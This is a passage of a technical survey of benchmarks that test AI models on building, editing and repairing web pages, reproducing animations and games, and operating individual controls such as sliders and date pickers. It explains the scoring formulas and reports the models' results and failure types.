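The model under test receives the faulty code and a definition of each fault type, and must find and fix the faults. In half of the repair tasks, it also gets screenshots of the faulty page and the correct one. Because the researchers know exactly which lines were changed to plant the faults, they have a correct version of every page for comparison.

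A model judges the edits and repairs from the code and from screenshots taken before and after. For new sites, an agent judge operates the page in a browser and writes its own test scripts. The judge works through a checklist, and the score is a harmonic mean. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the fractions of the available points that the page earned on each item:

score = *n* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

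A single bad failure lowers the harmonic mean that WebCompass uses much more than it lowers an ordinary average. Suppose a page is scored on ten items worth 10 points each, and it gets full marks on nine and zero on the item about a covered Pay button. The ordinary average is 90%. WebCompass counts the zero as one point to avoid dividing by zero, so the harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 10), or 53%. The covered button therefore removes almost half the marks, provided that the checklist has an item for it.

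These are the results for the three strongest model families in the paper, out of 100:

| Task | What the score measures | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | It runs | 77.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| New site | It does what the specification asks | 69.0 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| New site | Design quality | 62.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Edit | The changes are in the right places | 71.9 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
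| Edit | Old and new features work | 65.8 | 65.1 | 62.7 |
| Edit | The style is right | 60.8 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Repair | The change targets the cause | 48.5 | 54.2 | 41.2 |
| Repair | The controls work | 85.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Repair | The page matches the correct one | 65.7 | 72.0 | 58.7 |

Lei and colleagues call visual quality the most persistent bottleneck. Their results support this for editing, where style was the lowest of the three scores for all ten models they tested. For new sites, design quality was the lowest score for only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The other eight lost more points by leaving out or breaking what the specification required.

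Finding the fault was the hardest part of the repair tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at repairs, but 49% of its errors were faults that its changes had not addressed. In 8% to 12% of the commercial models' errors, their changes broke something new. The controls usually kept working, but this is a weak achievement because nine of the 11 types of fault rarely affect controls.

Models fixed text overlap reliably but fixed crowding much less reliably, probably because overlapping text is wrong on almost any page, while a 4-pixel gap is wrong only if the designer wanted a larger one. The model has to infer the intended spacing from the rest of the page.

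The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models tested and came first overall, by less than a point. On a sample of 200, its scores correlated with people's at 0.93 for new sites and 0.96 for repairs. This makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could still explain the lead. Judging cost an average of $4.66 per task, or about $7,100 for one model on the whole benchmark.

### When a different layout is also a good one

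Reference-based scoring can penalize a layout that works. If a design puts the Pay button below the order summary and a model puts it beside the summary, both layouts work for the shopper, but every score that measures distance from the design would fall.

Si and colleagues' data support the objection. They showed people 100 original pages beside copies by GPT-4V, without revealing which was which, and asked which was better designed. People preferred the copy 64% of the time. They judged only 49% of the copies similar enough to replace the original, so they must have preferred some copies that they considered too different to replace it. Si and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V had learned more modern design conventions than the original pages followed.

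In VISTA, systems that received only a written description had an average localisation score of 0.489. Systems that received screenshots and the structure of the design file, with the same freedom to choose their tools, scored 0.600. Much of the first group's shortfall is not error, because a system that has never seen a design cannot be wrong to depart from it. The small gap also suggests that the score rewards common conventions, such as a search box at the top of the page, as well as careful copying.

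Whether distance from a reference design counts as an error depends on the request. If a client supplies a finished design and asks for that page, a misplaced button is a mistake even if it looks good. Vision2Web's static tasks are of this kind. But if someone asks for "a simple shop", there is no single correct design to compare against. Human votes and checks inside the page, such as whether anything covers a button, suit that request better.

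For WebCompass, Lei and colleagues had a model expand vague requests into detailed design documents, so that fewer layouts would count as valid. They accept that the benchmark therefore mostly tests how well models follow instructions and reveals little about how models interpret a vague idea.

Comparing how two browsers draw the same code also avoids the objection. *XBIDetective* (Grewal, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that opens a website in Firefox and Chrome and uses a vision model to look for differences. The work was done with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Both browsers load the same page, so a difference is much more likely to be a fault, in either the browser or the code.

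Some differences are still harmless, because adverts and moving content change between visits. The tool takes five screenshots a second apart and overlays them, so a moving carousel appears as a blur that the model can ignore. On 1,052 websites from bug reports, a specially trained version scored 79% at identifying real differences. In a larger run, it struggled with pop-ups and content that changed at every reload.

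### Visual regression testing

Software teams have a developer decide which differences matter. When a visual regression test finds a difference from the approved screenshot, called the baseline, the developer either approves the new screenshot as the baseline or fixes the code.

Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?*, studied 307 pull requests in which somebody had linked to a result from Chromatic, a service that runs these tests. After removing duplicates, broken links and similar cases, they classified 189 issues. An issue could have more than one label:

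| Type of issue | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as shifted elements | 75 | 39.7% |
| Appearance, such as a box that changed size | 52 | 27.5% |
| Colour | 28 | 14.8% |
| Text | 18 | 9.5% |
| State, such as an undefined value on the screen | 13 | 6.9% |
| Problems with the test itself | 12 | 6.3% |
| Images | 8 | 4.2% |

Most issues concerned style, but 35 of the 189 (18.5%) had other origins. These included content that vanished, components in the wrong state, and differences too small for anyone to see. In one project, a variable without a value showed users the word "undefined" or something similar. In another, a colour changed because of an earlier pull request that had modified unrelated files, so developers would have had little reason to write a unit test for it.

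The baseline image can also be wrong. In one case, the comparison showed that a column had become narrower, and a developer argued that the old width had been the mistake. A benchmark that scored the new page by its distance from the baseline would have marked the correction as an error.

Pull requests with a linked test result took a median of 4.5 days to merge and had a median of 10 comments, compared with 1.2 days and 1 comment for a sample from the same projects that included images but no test results. Watanabe and colleagues caution that the tests may not explain the difference, since the pull requests with test results also changed more files (a median of 7, compared with 4).

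The study covers only results that someone raised in a discussion. It leaves out differences that developers approved without discussion, so the 18.5% is probably not the share for all failed visual tests. The researchers also excluded 61 issues about new interface components, which had no approved image yet.

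## Motion faults: wrong path, speed or moment

A cart drawer that jumps open instead of sliding for 300 milliseconds has a motion fault. Such faults can occur on many pages, because animation is common on the web. *AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang and Li, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 8 million mobile pages, 77% of which use the CSS `animation` property. Zhang and Li describe web animation as functional rather than decorative, because it shows that the page has responded, connects one page state to the next, and directs the user's attention.

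### Four ways for motion to go wrong

Zhang and Li had AI models rebuild animated pages from video recordings, and they examined the models' mistakes on two pages in detail. One is a gallery page where two clusters of photos rotate in depth, and then a headline emerges line by line from behind a mask. The other is a portfolio page where a loading icon plays on a dark screen, coloured layers sweep upward, a name appears letter by letter, and four photos fade in one after another.

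Motion failures fall into four types:

- **The component never moves.** It stays still, appears fully formed or is missing. GLM 5.3 Flash left out the portfolio's loading screen and curtain.
- **It takes the wrong path or changes in the wrong way.** Claude Fable 5.1 made the gallery photos fade in and drift towards the bottom left instead of rotating in place.
- **It moves at the wrong speed.** A drawer that takes 1.5 seconds to open instead of 0.3 ends up in the right place, but the shopper has to wait.
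- **It moves at the wrong moment or in the wrong order.** GPT-6 Sol showed the gallery photos before the navigation bar, which should have been there from the start.

A single animation can fail in several ways. In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's version of the portfolio, the four photos slid up from below together instead of fading in place one by one.

A component can have an animation in its code and never move. Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Animation2Code*, trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on examples of animation code. After training, the share of its outputs that declared an animation but produced a still picture rose from 4.4% to between 9.0% and 11.8%, depending on the training method. A text-only check for animation rules could pass such a page. It could also pass the cart drawer, whose stylesheet animates the wrong property.

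### What a few screenshots leave open

Suppose a tester takes screenshots of the drawer at 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds. A drawer that slides steadily is 360 pixels from its final position in the first screenshot, 180 in the second and 0 in the third. A drawer that waits 100 milliseconds and then slides the whole distance in the next 100 produces the same three screenshots, although it starts late and moves three times too fast. Another screenshot at 75 milliseconds would distinguish the two drawers, but other faulty motions could still match all four screenshots.

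Repeating motion is even easier to misread. If a loading icon turns once a second, pictures taken a second apart show it in the same position, so it looks still. Pictures taken half a second apart show it facing opposite ways, so they don't show whether it turns clockwise or anticlockwise.

In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks such as ArtifactsBench because a few staged screenshots give only sparse evidence about movement.

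The same problem affects the models that write the pages. When a model could not accept video, Zhang and Li gave it two frames per second of the recording. Frames 500 milliseconds apart can catch a 300-millisecond slide at most once, and have a 40% chance of missing it. The model would then get a frame with the drawer closed followed by one with it open, and nothing showing how it moved.

### How AnimWeb-Bench records and tracks a page

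AnimWeb-Bench, published in November 2026, tests whether a model can rebuild a complete page, including its animation. Its 124 pages come from Awwwards, a showcase where professional designers and developers review websites. The benchmark covers only animations that play automatically as the page loads. The researchers recorded each page at 30 frames a second in a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel window, and the recordings last 5.9 seconds on average. Three doctoral students checked every recording and corrected the labels a model had proposed for its animations. The benchmark includes 33 types of animation, and 91.9% of the pages combine several.

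The model receives the recording and the page's images, icons and videos, and writes a single HTML file. The software records the result the same way it recorded the original, then compares the two videos.

It first looks for keyframes, the frames in which the page has settled. For each moment, it compares a frame from 0.2 seconds earlier with one from 0.2 seconds later, averages the change in brightness over all pixels, and turns the result into a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarity stays near 1 while the page is still and dips while something moves. The keyframes are the first frame after each dip, plus the first and last frames of the video. For the cart drawer, they would show the drawer closed and then open.

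The software then finds the frame in the generated video that best matches each keyframe, keeping the frames in order. Appearance counts for 85% of the match and timing for 15%. The software then scores the matched frames for layout, text, colour and overall visual similarity.

The motion scores cover the segments between keyframes. A detector draws a box around every component it finds in every frame, and the software links boxes in neighbouring frames if they overlap, look alike and lie close together. Each component then has a track, which records its position and size over time. The software pairs each track in the original with the most similar track in the copy, starting with those that contain the same text, and calculates four scores from 0 to 1 for each pair:

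- **Position** is 1 − *d*/√2, where *d* is the distance between the two centres, measured in fractions of the screen's width and height.
- **Size** is the square root of the width ratio times the height ratio, with the smaller value divided by the larger in each.
- **Velocity** compares direction and speed.
- **Appearance** compares the pictures inside the two boxes, using CLIP.

The software averages each score over every moment when either component is on screen, and a moment with only one of them present scores 0. If a headline should be visible throughout a two-second segment but appears a second late, it can earn at most 0.5 on any of the four scores.

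Missing and invented components lower the result further. The software adds up the scores of the matched pairs, then divides by the total number of components in the two videos minus the number of pairs. If each video has ten components and eight of them match perfectly, the score is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67.

### Working through the velocity formula

Zhang and Li adapted their velocity formula from Animation2Code. For each moment, it is half the sum of two numbers:

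*V* = ½ × (direction agreement + slower speed / faster speed)

Direction agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A negative result counts as 0. *V* is 1 if neither component moves and 0 if only one does.

| The copy's movement | Direction agreement | Speed ratio | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
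| Same direction, same speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same direction, half the speed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Same direction, a tenth of the speed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Right angle, same speed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opposite direction, same speed | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A drawer that drops from the top of the screen instead of sliding in from the right would therefore earn 0.5 while it moved, and one that does not move at all would earn nothing. Partial credit is arguably fair because the first drawer moves at the right pace and a shopper would notice that the page had responded.

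A model that matched the speed and chose every direction at random would average 0.5, because the cosines of random directions average 0. Giving 0.5 to a right-angled path is therefore too generous if the score means that the motion is half right. The position score corrects this only slightly, because a component that is a tenth of the screen's width out of place still scores 0.93.

The formula penalizes small differences in pace more heavily. Many designers make a drawer start and stop gently instead of moving at a constant speed. If the original moves at a constant speed and the copy speeds up and slows down smoothly, over the same distance and in the same 300 milliseconds, the copy scores about 0.82 on average, though few shoppers would notice the difference.

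A drawer that moves at half speed can also score lower than the table suggests. It takes 600 milliseconds to cover the distance, so it is still moving for 300 milliseconds after the original has stopped. If the software compares the videos moment by moment, the copy scores 0.75 for the first half of its movement and 0 for the second, an average of 0.375.

### What the models scored

Zhang and Li tested 14 models, and these are the results for six of them:

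| Model | Layout | Overall visual similarity | Position | Size | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

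All 14 models scored lower on every motion measure than on any appearance measure, and lowest on velocity. The best velocity score was 0.30, from GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the points that GPT-6 Astra lost on velocity probably had little to do with speed or direction. Its position score was 0.45, even though the position formula deducts little for a misplaced component. If its components were typically a tenth of the screen out of place, they must have been matched and on the screen at the same time as the originals only about half the time. Their velocity score during that half would have averaged about 0.62. By this rough estimate, nearly three quarters of the lost velocity points came from components that were missing, extra, mistimed or impossible to match.

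Some of those components may have been correct. If the detector loses a component in one video but not in the other, the score falls even if the page is faithful. Slow movement is also hard to measure. A component that drifts 60 pixels in four seconds moves half a pixel per frame, so a one-pixel error in drawing its box could completely change its apparent speed and direction.

Zhang and Li warn against comparing the absolute values of the appearance and motion scores, which are on different scales. The procedure favours appearance because the software searches the generated video for the best visual match to each keyframe, so a page that reaches the right state late loses little on appearance. Its motion scores are zero for every moment when a component is missing.

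The velocity scores are further evidence that motion is harder. Across the 14 models, they averaged 0.19 on pages with movement across the screen and 0.33 on pages where components only appeared or faded in. They averaged 0.13 on pages with rapid, continuous changes and 0.30 on pages that switched between two clear states. The layout score also fell on the rapid pages, but by 23%, compared with 56% for velocity.

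The hardest types included card flips, twinkling, shaking, scrambled text and counting numbers, which change at almost every frame. Only two pages have a card flip and only three have scrambled text, so the difficulty ranking of individual types is uncertain.

### How people judged the motion

Five people with web development experience compared copies of 50 pages by eight models with copies by a ninth, Qwen3.8 Max. For each page, they watched the original recording and the two copies without knowing which model had made which. They then chose the better copy, or declared a tie, separately for appearance and for animation. The majority preferred GPT-6 Astra's copy to Qwen3.8 Max's on 94% of pages for appearance and 92% for animation.

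The automatic scores agreed fairly well with these 400 verdicts. Their rank correlations with people's preferences ranged from 0.67, for velocity, to 0.74.

All eight models won less often on animation than on appearance, which Zhang and Li see as another sign that motion is harder to reproduce. For four of the weaker models, ties rose from 12–20% on appearance to 30–40% on animation. Zhang and Li suggest that when neither copy follows the original closely, people have little reason to prefer one.

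Ties could also mean that people find motion harder to judge. Ji and colleagues had 65 people compare pairs of animations. Their agreement was 0.81 for appearance and 0.73 for motion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing two copies also doesn't measure how far either falls short of the original. The human results therefore support the ranking of the models better than the claim that motion is harder to reproduce.

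### Benchmarks of simpler or user-triggered motion

Three related benchmarks also start from video but test different things:

| Benchmark | What moves | What starts it | How it judges the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimWeb-Bench | Components of a complete real page | The page loading | Tracks of components |
| Animation2Code | A single graphic, such as a loading icon | The page loading | Tracks of points |
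| WebVR | Parts of a page written by AI | Scrolling or hovering | A model answers yes-or-no questions about the video |
| IWR-Bench | Parts of a copied real page | Clicks, typing and other actions | Not scored, apart from the state it leads to |

**Animation2Code** has 1,069 animations from CodePen, a site where developers share small pieces of web code. The software crops each video to the part that moves, so the animation's place on the page does not affect the score. To score appearance, it stretches or compresses time to line up the most similar frames. To score motion, it tracks points on the graphic and compares each point's movement with the most similar movement in the other video. Several points may match the same point, which makes the score fairly lenient.

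GPT-5.4 had the best appearance score, 0.84, but no model scored above 0.32 for motion. Raising the rate from one frame every two seconds to 16 a second improved Gemini 3 Flash's motion score by at most 0.04, so the small number of frames that models received explains little of the gap.

AnimWeb-Bench gives some reason to think that richer input can help a model that has tools. When Claude Code received the video file and could extract any frames from it, it beat Claude Opus 5, the model it runs on, on all eight measures. When it received only the two frames a second, it did worse than Opus 5 on all eight. Zhang and Li also tried letting a coding agent record and watch its own page.

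**WebVR**'s software scrolls each of its 175 pages, hovers over the elements and records the result. A model then answers between 32 and 248 yes-or-no questions about each recording, such as whether a hover animation plays. Dai and colleagues argue that comparing videos frame by frame lowers the score for harmless differences in pace, as the velocity formula does with the gentle drawer. Yes-or-no questions avoid this but can't give partial credit for a movement that is nearly right.

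Kimi K2.5 had the best WebVR score for interaction and motion, 60.1 out of 100, compared with 87.4 for general appearance. Kimi K2.5 was also the judge, and GPT-5.2 was only 0.1 points behind. AI models wrote the reference pages, and Dai and colleagues removed every question that the chosen reference page failed. WebVR therefore covers only motion that AI models could already produce, so its scores probably overstate how well they handle motion.

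**IWR-Bench** (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests longer sequences of actions. Its 113 tasks, with 1,001 actions, come from recordings of people using 100 real websites. An automated browser repeats the actions on the copy, and a model judges screenshots from before and after. Chen and colleagues deliberately take these screenshots when the page has settled. This makes the results more stable, but the movement between the states isn't scored, so the jumping cart drawer would pass.

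GPT-5 did best, completing 24.4% of the actions and scoring 64.3 for appearance. The appearance score covers only the states that a page reached, so it leaves out failed actions. These results are from September 2025, and newer models may do much better.

### Games, where input, timing and physics must agree

A faulty animation is an irritation on most pages, but it can make a game unusable because the movement is part of the rules. In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The paddle has to follow the keys, the ball has to keep a playable speed, and the program has to detect when the ball hits the paddle.

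An object's path, speed or timing can be wrong even when the code looks sensible. If a program moves a ball 10 pixels every frame, the ball travels 600 pixels a second on a 60-hertz screen and 1,200 on a 120-hertz one. If a small ball moves 40 pixels between frames and the program checks for collisions once per frame, the ball can pass through a paddle 15 pixels thick. A unit test that places the ball on the paddle and checks that it bounces would miss both faults.

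*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written specifications for 111 browser games. An agent judge based on GPT-5.4 then played each game in Chrome for up to two hours and labelled it excellent, usable or unusable. A usable game has a playable main path but lesser defects. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 76.9% of its games at least usable but only 20.2% excellent. Across all models, the share of usable games fell from about 75% on the two easiest difficulty levels to 12.6% on the hardest, which has only seven games.

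A Breakout game written by Kimi K2.5 loaded correctly, but an error in its physics code stopped the controls from working once play began. In a Gold Miner game, where the player times the release of a swinging hook, the hook moved too fast for players to progress reliably. A screenshot would not show this speed fault.

An AI judge may not reliably tell whether a game is too fast, because a model usually takes longer than a person to look at the screen and respond. The judge partly avoids this problem by setting up a rare state, such as a Tetris board with four lines almost complete, and then making the last move with a real key press. This works well for checking the rules, but it does not show whether a person could keep up with the game.

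You et al. compared the judge's ratings with people's on 43 games. At its highest reasoning setting, the judge agreed with them 85% of the time on whether a game was usable, but only 50% of the time on the exact label. It rated 12 games as only usable when people had rated them excellent, so the 20.2% figure is probably too low.

In other game benchmarks, an agent plays an existing game and then rebuilds it. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 25 web games at five levels of difficulty. The agent could click, press keys and take screenshots, but could not see the code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% overall, and the other five models scored between 4.0% and 43.0%.

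These scores show almost nothing about motion. All 25 games are puzzles or turn-based board games, such as Sokoban and Connect Four, so their rules do not depend on how fast a piece moves. The judges check the rules by reading the code and the appearance by looking at pairs of screenshots, so a piece that jumped instead of sliding would not lower the score.

*GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of the original and the copy instead. Agents rebuilt 100 games, 77 of which run in real time, in the Godot game engine rather than as web pages. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 55.1 out of 100. All seven systems scored lower on real-time games than on games that wait for the player.

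That gap does not prove that timing was the problem, because real-time games also show less at the start, and the agents rarely played long enough to see the rest. Most of the lost points came from behaviour that was missing from the copy. Criteria that specify a number provide better evidence. Copies lost 15.9% of the points on these criteria to incorrect behaviour, compared with 9.6% on other criteria for rules and game flow. Agents often worked out that something happened but got the amount wrong.

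### When the faithful animation is the wrong one

All the video benchmarks treat the original motion as correct, but large movements on a screen can cause dizziness, nausea or headaches in people with vestibular disorders, which affect the sense of balance. The rotating photos and the curtain that sweeps across the whole screen can have this effect.

Operating systems therefore let users request less motion, and a page can detect this setting through the CSS feature `prefers-reduced-motion`. The page might then replace a slide with a short fade, or show the result at once. Zhang and Li cite a survey in which about half of all pages had a rule for this setting.

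AnimWeb-Bench has one reference video for each page, so a model cannot learn from it how the original page behaves when a user has turned on the reduced-motion setting. A copy that ignored the setting would score as well as one that followed it.

Playwright can simulate the reduced-motion setting, so a tester can check whether a page respects it by opening the page twice, once with the setting off and once with it on. The cart drawer should slide when the setting is off. When it is on, a drawer that appears immediately is correct, even though it would score 0 for velocity against a recording of the slide.

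## Operating a single control: sliders, date pickers and tables

Benchmarks for browser agents start from a page that already works, so a failure counts against the agent or its harness.

Most of these benchmarks give the agent a whole task, such as buying a train ticket, and report the share of tasks it completes. A failure is hard to diagnose because the agent may have misunderstood the request, lost track of its progress, or picked the right date but not pressed the button to confirm it.

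### Why test one control at a time

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, explain the problem with a short calculation. Suppose an errand depends on five controls, and an agent operates each one correctly 80% of the time. If the results are independent and a single mistake ruins the errand, the agent completes it with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

To complete 80% of such errands, the agent would need to get each control right about 96% of the time. The 33% also doesn't show which controls cause the failures. An agent that always gets four controls right and the fifth only a third of the time would have the same score, but it needs practice on just one. The calculation is rough, because agents sometimes notice a mistake and try again.

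Li and Waldo's *WebSuite* (2024) was an early attempt to trace failures to particular controls. Every control on its test pages logged what happened to it. The two agents they tested had trouble with sliders, switches and table filters. When one agent had to show only the orders from the USA, it searched the customers' names for "USA".

Li and Waldo's results also show that small tests can mislead. The other agent, SeeAct, was good at clicking links in isolated tasks. On a shopping site, it failed to open any of the 13 search results it tried, because it aimed at the box around each link instead of the link itself.

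### ComponentBench: 97 kinds of control

Guan and colleagues published ComponentBench in August 2026. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 types of component, or 2,910 in total. Components are controls, such as date pickers, that developers usually take from a library, and almost all the benchmark's pages use one of three popular libraries (Ant Design, MUI and Mantine).

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions and Claude Code built the pages. A person then did every task twice, and the researchers fixed the broken tasks this exposed. The shorter of the two recordings became the human reference. The person took a median of two steps and an average of 4.8 seconds per task.

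One task shows a page with three small tables that look alike: Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then apply the filters. A script checks four things:

- The payment filter on Invoices is set to "Late".
- The currency filter on Invoices is set to "EUR".
- Orders and Payouts have no filters.
- The agent has pressed the Apply button that belongs to Invoices.

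An agent fails if it chooses both filters and stops, because the choices have not taken effect. The script checks what Guan and colleagues call the committed end state. Flipping a switch that works immediately is enough, but for many other controls the agent also has to press Apply, Save or OK. The agent has 20 steps and cannot read the values that the script expects.

### Four ways of showing the page to an agent

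The researchers ran the same tasks with four combinations of what the agent sees and how it acts:

- **Accessibility tree:** the agent gets a screenshot and the text of the tree, and refers to elements by their identifiers.
- **Numbered marks:** the agent gets a screenshot with a number drawn on each control, and refers to the numbers.
- **Pixels:** the agent gets only the screenshot, and has to give coordinates.
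- **Browser Use:** an open-source framework of that name gives the agent a screenshot and a list of elements from the DOM. The agent can take up to four actions in each step, so its limit is effectively 80 actions instead of 20.

These are the percentages of tasks that six models passed:

| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
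| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with pixels alone, on identical pages. Replacing the tree's text with numbered marks lowered its pass rate by only 4.6 points, while requiring coordinates instead of numbers lowered it by another 29.6. So its main difficulty was probably hitting the right spot, although the numbers also showed which parts of the page it could click.

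GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini did better with plain pixels than with numbered marks. The marks may mostly be clutter for models that can already aim well.

Clutter on the page can also change whether an agent does better with pixels or the tree. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 passed 86.1% of tasks with pixels and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages, it passed 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree. Comparing agents on tidy demonstration pages could therefore lead to the wrong choice of setup for a crowded online shop or an office system.

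Agents can also be given fuller text than an accessibility tree. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the page's whole HTML, including some of its style information, for 330 tasks in workplace software. The HTML was about eight times as long as the tree. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with the HTML. But the success rate of the much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and it more often tried to use elements that did not exist.

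The stronger models gained most on filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. They also made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the models used the style rules to work out which element was on top, information that the accessibility tree usually lacks.

Screenshots and accessibility trees each leave something out. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy pop-up over it. An agent using screenshots recognised the pop-up but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. An agent using the accessibility tree did not realise that the pop-up blocked the page, and kept trying to use the controls behind it.

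Text views help many agents, but not every application provides clean structured data about its controls. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of work across computers, phones and the web, therefore uses screenshots for its main results.

### The controls that people find easy

The hardest controls in ComponentBench include several that a person operates with one movement of the mouse. The pass rates below are averages over the six models and all four views:

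| Control | Agents' pass rate | Person's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns that the user can resize | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Splitter (a bar that divides two panels) | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Range slider (two handles, such as a lowest and a highest price) | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Rich text editor | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Board with cards to drag between columns | 52.1% | 1.4 |
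| The browser's own drop-down list | 53.1% | 1.4 |

Most of these controls require dragging. To widen a column, the agent has to find a line a few pixels thick and drag it the right distance. A person watches the column grow and stops when it is wide enough, but an agent usually chooses the start and end points from one screenshot and sees the result afterwards. *ShowUI-π* (2025) describes dragging as a continuous action that needs visual feedback during the movement, and criticises benchmarks that reduce it to a start and an end point.

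Other tests also find that models are weak at dragging. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) tested whether models could mark the start and end of a drag on a screenshot, for sliders, text selection, spreadsheet cells and resizing. Every leading model tested scored below 30%. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 60 tasks in Scratch, a programming tool with movable blocks. Each task took a single drag, and GPT-5 completed 23.33% of them on its first attempt.

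Dragging has little effect on most benchmark scores because the tasks rarely require it. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, had a model label the skills needed for 15,700 tasks from four well-known web benchmarks, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. They then built 65 websites that test a wider range of skills. All ten open-weight agents they tested did worst on dragging and similar gestures, averaging 12.4%, compared with 38.0% on the next weakest skill.

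The best view depends on the control, as ComponentBench's averages for five families of controls show, in per cent:

| Family | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 29.7 |
| Sliders and other continuous controls | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Text and code editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 83.6 |
| Dates and times | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 83.4 |
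| Buttons, links and navigation | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 97.3 |

Browser Use has the best overall scores but the worst result for drag and drop. Guan and colleagues found that its method of acting on DOM elements could not reproduce a real drag on tasks such as moving cards across a board. A team that chose a harness by its total score would therefore get one that handles dragging poorly.

Date pickers are also difficult because they come in so many forms. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of agents for business software, has 20 date-picker tasks that differ in eight ways, including whether the user clicks or types, whether the calendar pops up or stays on the page, and which dates are allowed. An agent that has learned to page through one calendar may have to learn the next one from scratch.

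### Slower than a person, even when they succeed

The fastest combination of model and input in ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks, averaged 14.2 seconds on the tasks it solved, 3.7 times the human reference of 3.9 seconds for the same tasks. GPT-5 mini with pixels alone averaged 71.8 seconds, 21.5 times the human reference. These averages exclude any time spent on failed attempts.

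The reference came from someone who did each task twice and kept the shorter recording, which favours the person. But when two other people repeated 278 of the tasks, their step counts typically differed by only about 5%. Even in their successful attempts, agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people on the same tasks. Guan and colleagues consider the action counts more reliable than the times, which also vary with the speed of the service that runs the model.

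### What goes wrong

The researchers used a program to classify 8,864 failed runs from five models based on the agents' recorded actions. They also had GPT-5.4 read the actions and screenshots from 2,752 failures by one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and assign its own labels.

| Failure | Sorted by the program | Labelled by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right slider or meter but could not set the value | 20.2% | no such category |
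| Lost a temporary state, such as an open menu or selected text | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Did not confirm the choice | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Used the wrong element, such as the wrong one of three tables | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repeated itself without progress | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Did not know how the control works | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failed to carry out a drag | 4.3% | no such category |
| Chose the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
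| Other or unclear | 8.4% | 0.3% |

The two columns differ too much to rank the causes with confidence. They use different labels and models, and the program starts with a guess based on the control, so it counts a slider failure as a problem with setting the value unless the record shows another cause. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the category of five of the 20 sample cases it rechecked.

One task was to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The meter was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel represented about one percentage point. GPT-5.4 mini found the correct row at once but moved the meter only from 15% to 28%, in a series of small drags, before running out of steps.

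In another case, GPT-5 mini had to move the role "Editor" from one list to another, but it moved "Admin" from the row above instead. It later moved Editor too, but never put Admin back. The drag worked, so better dragging would not have helped.

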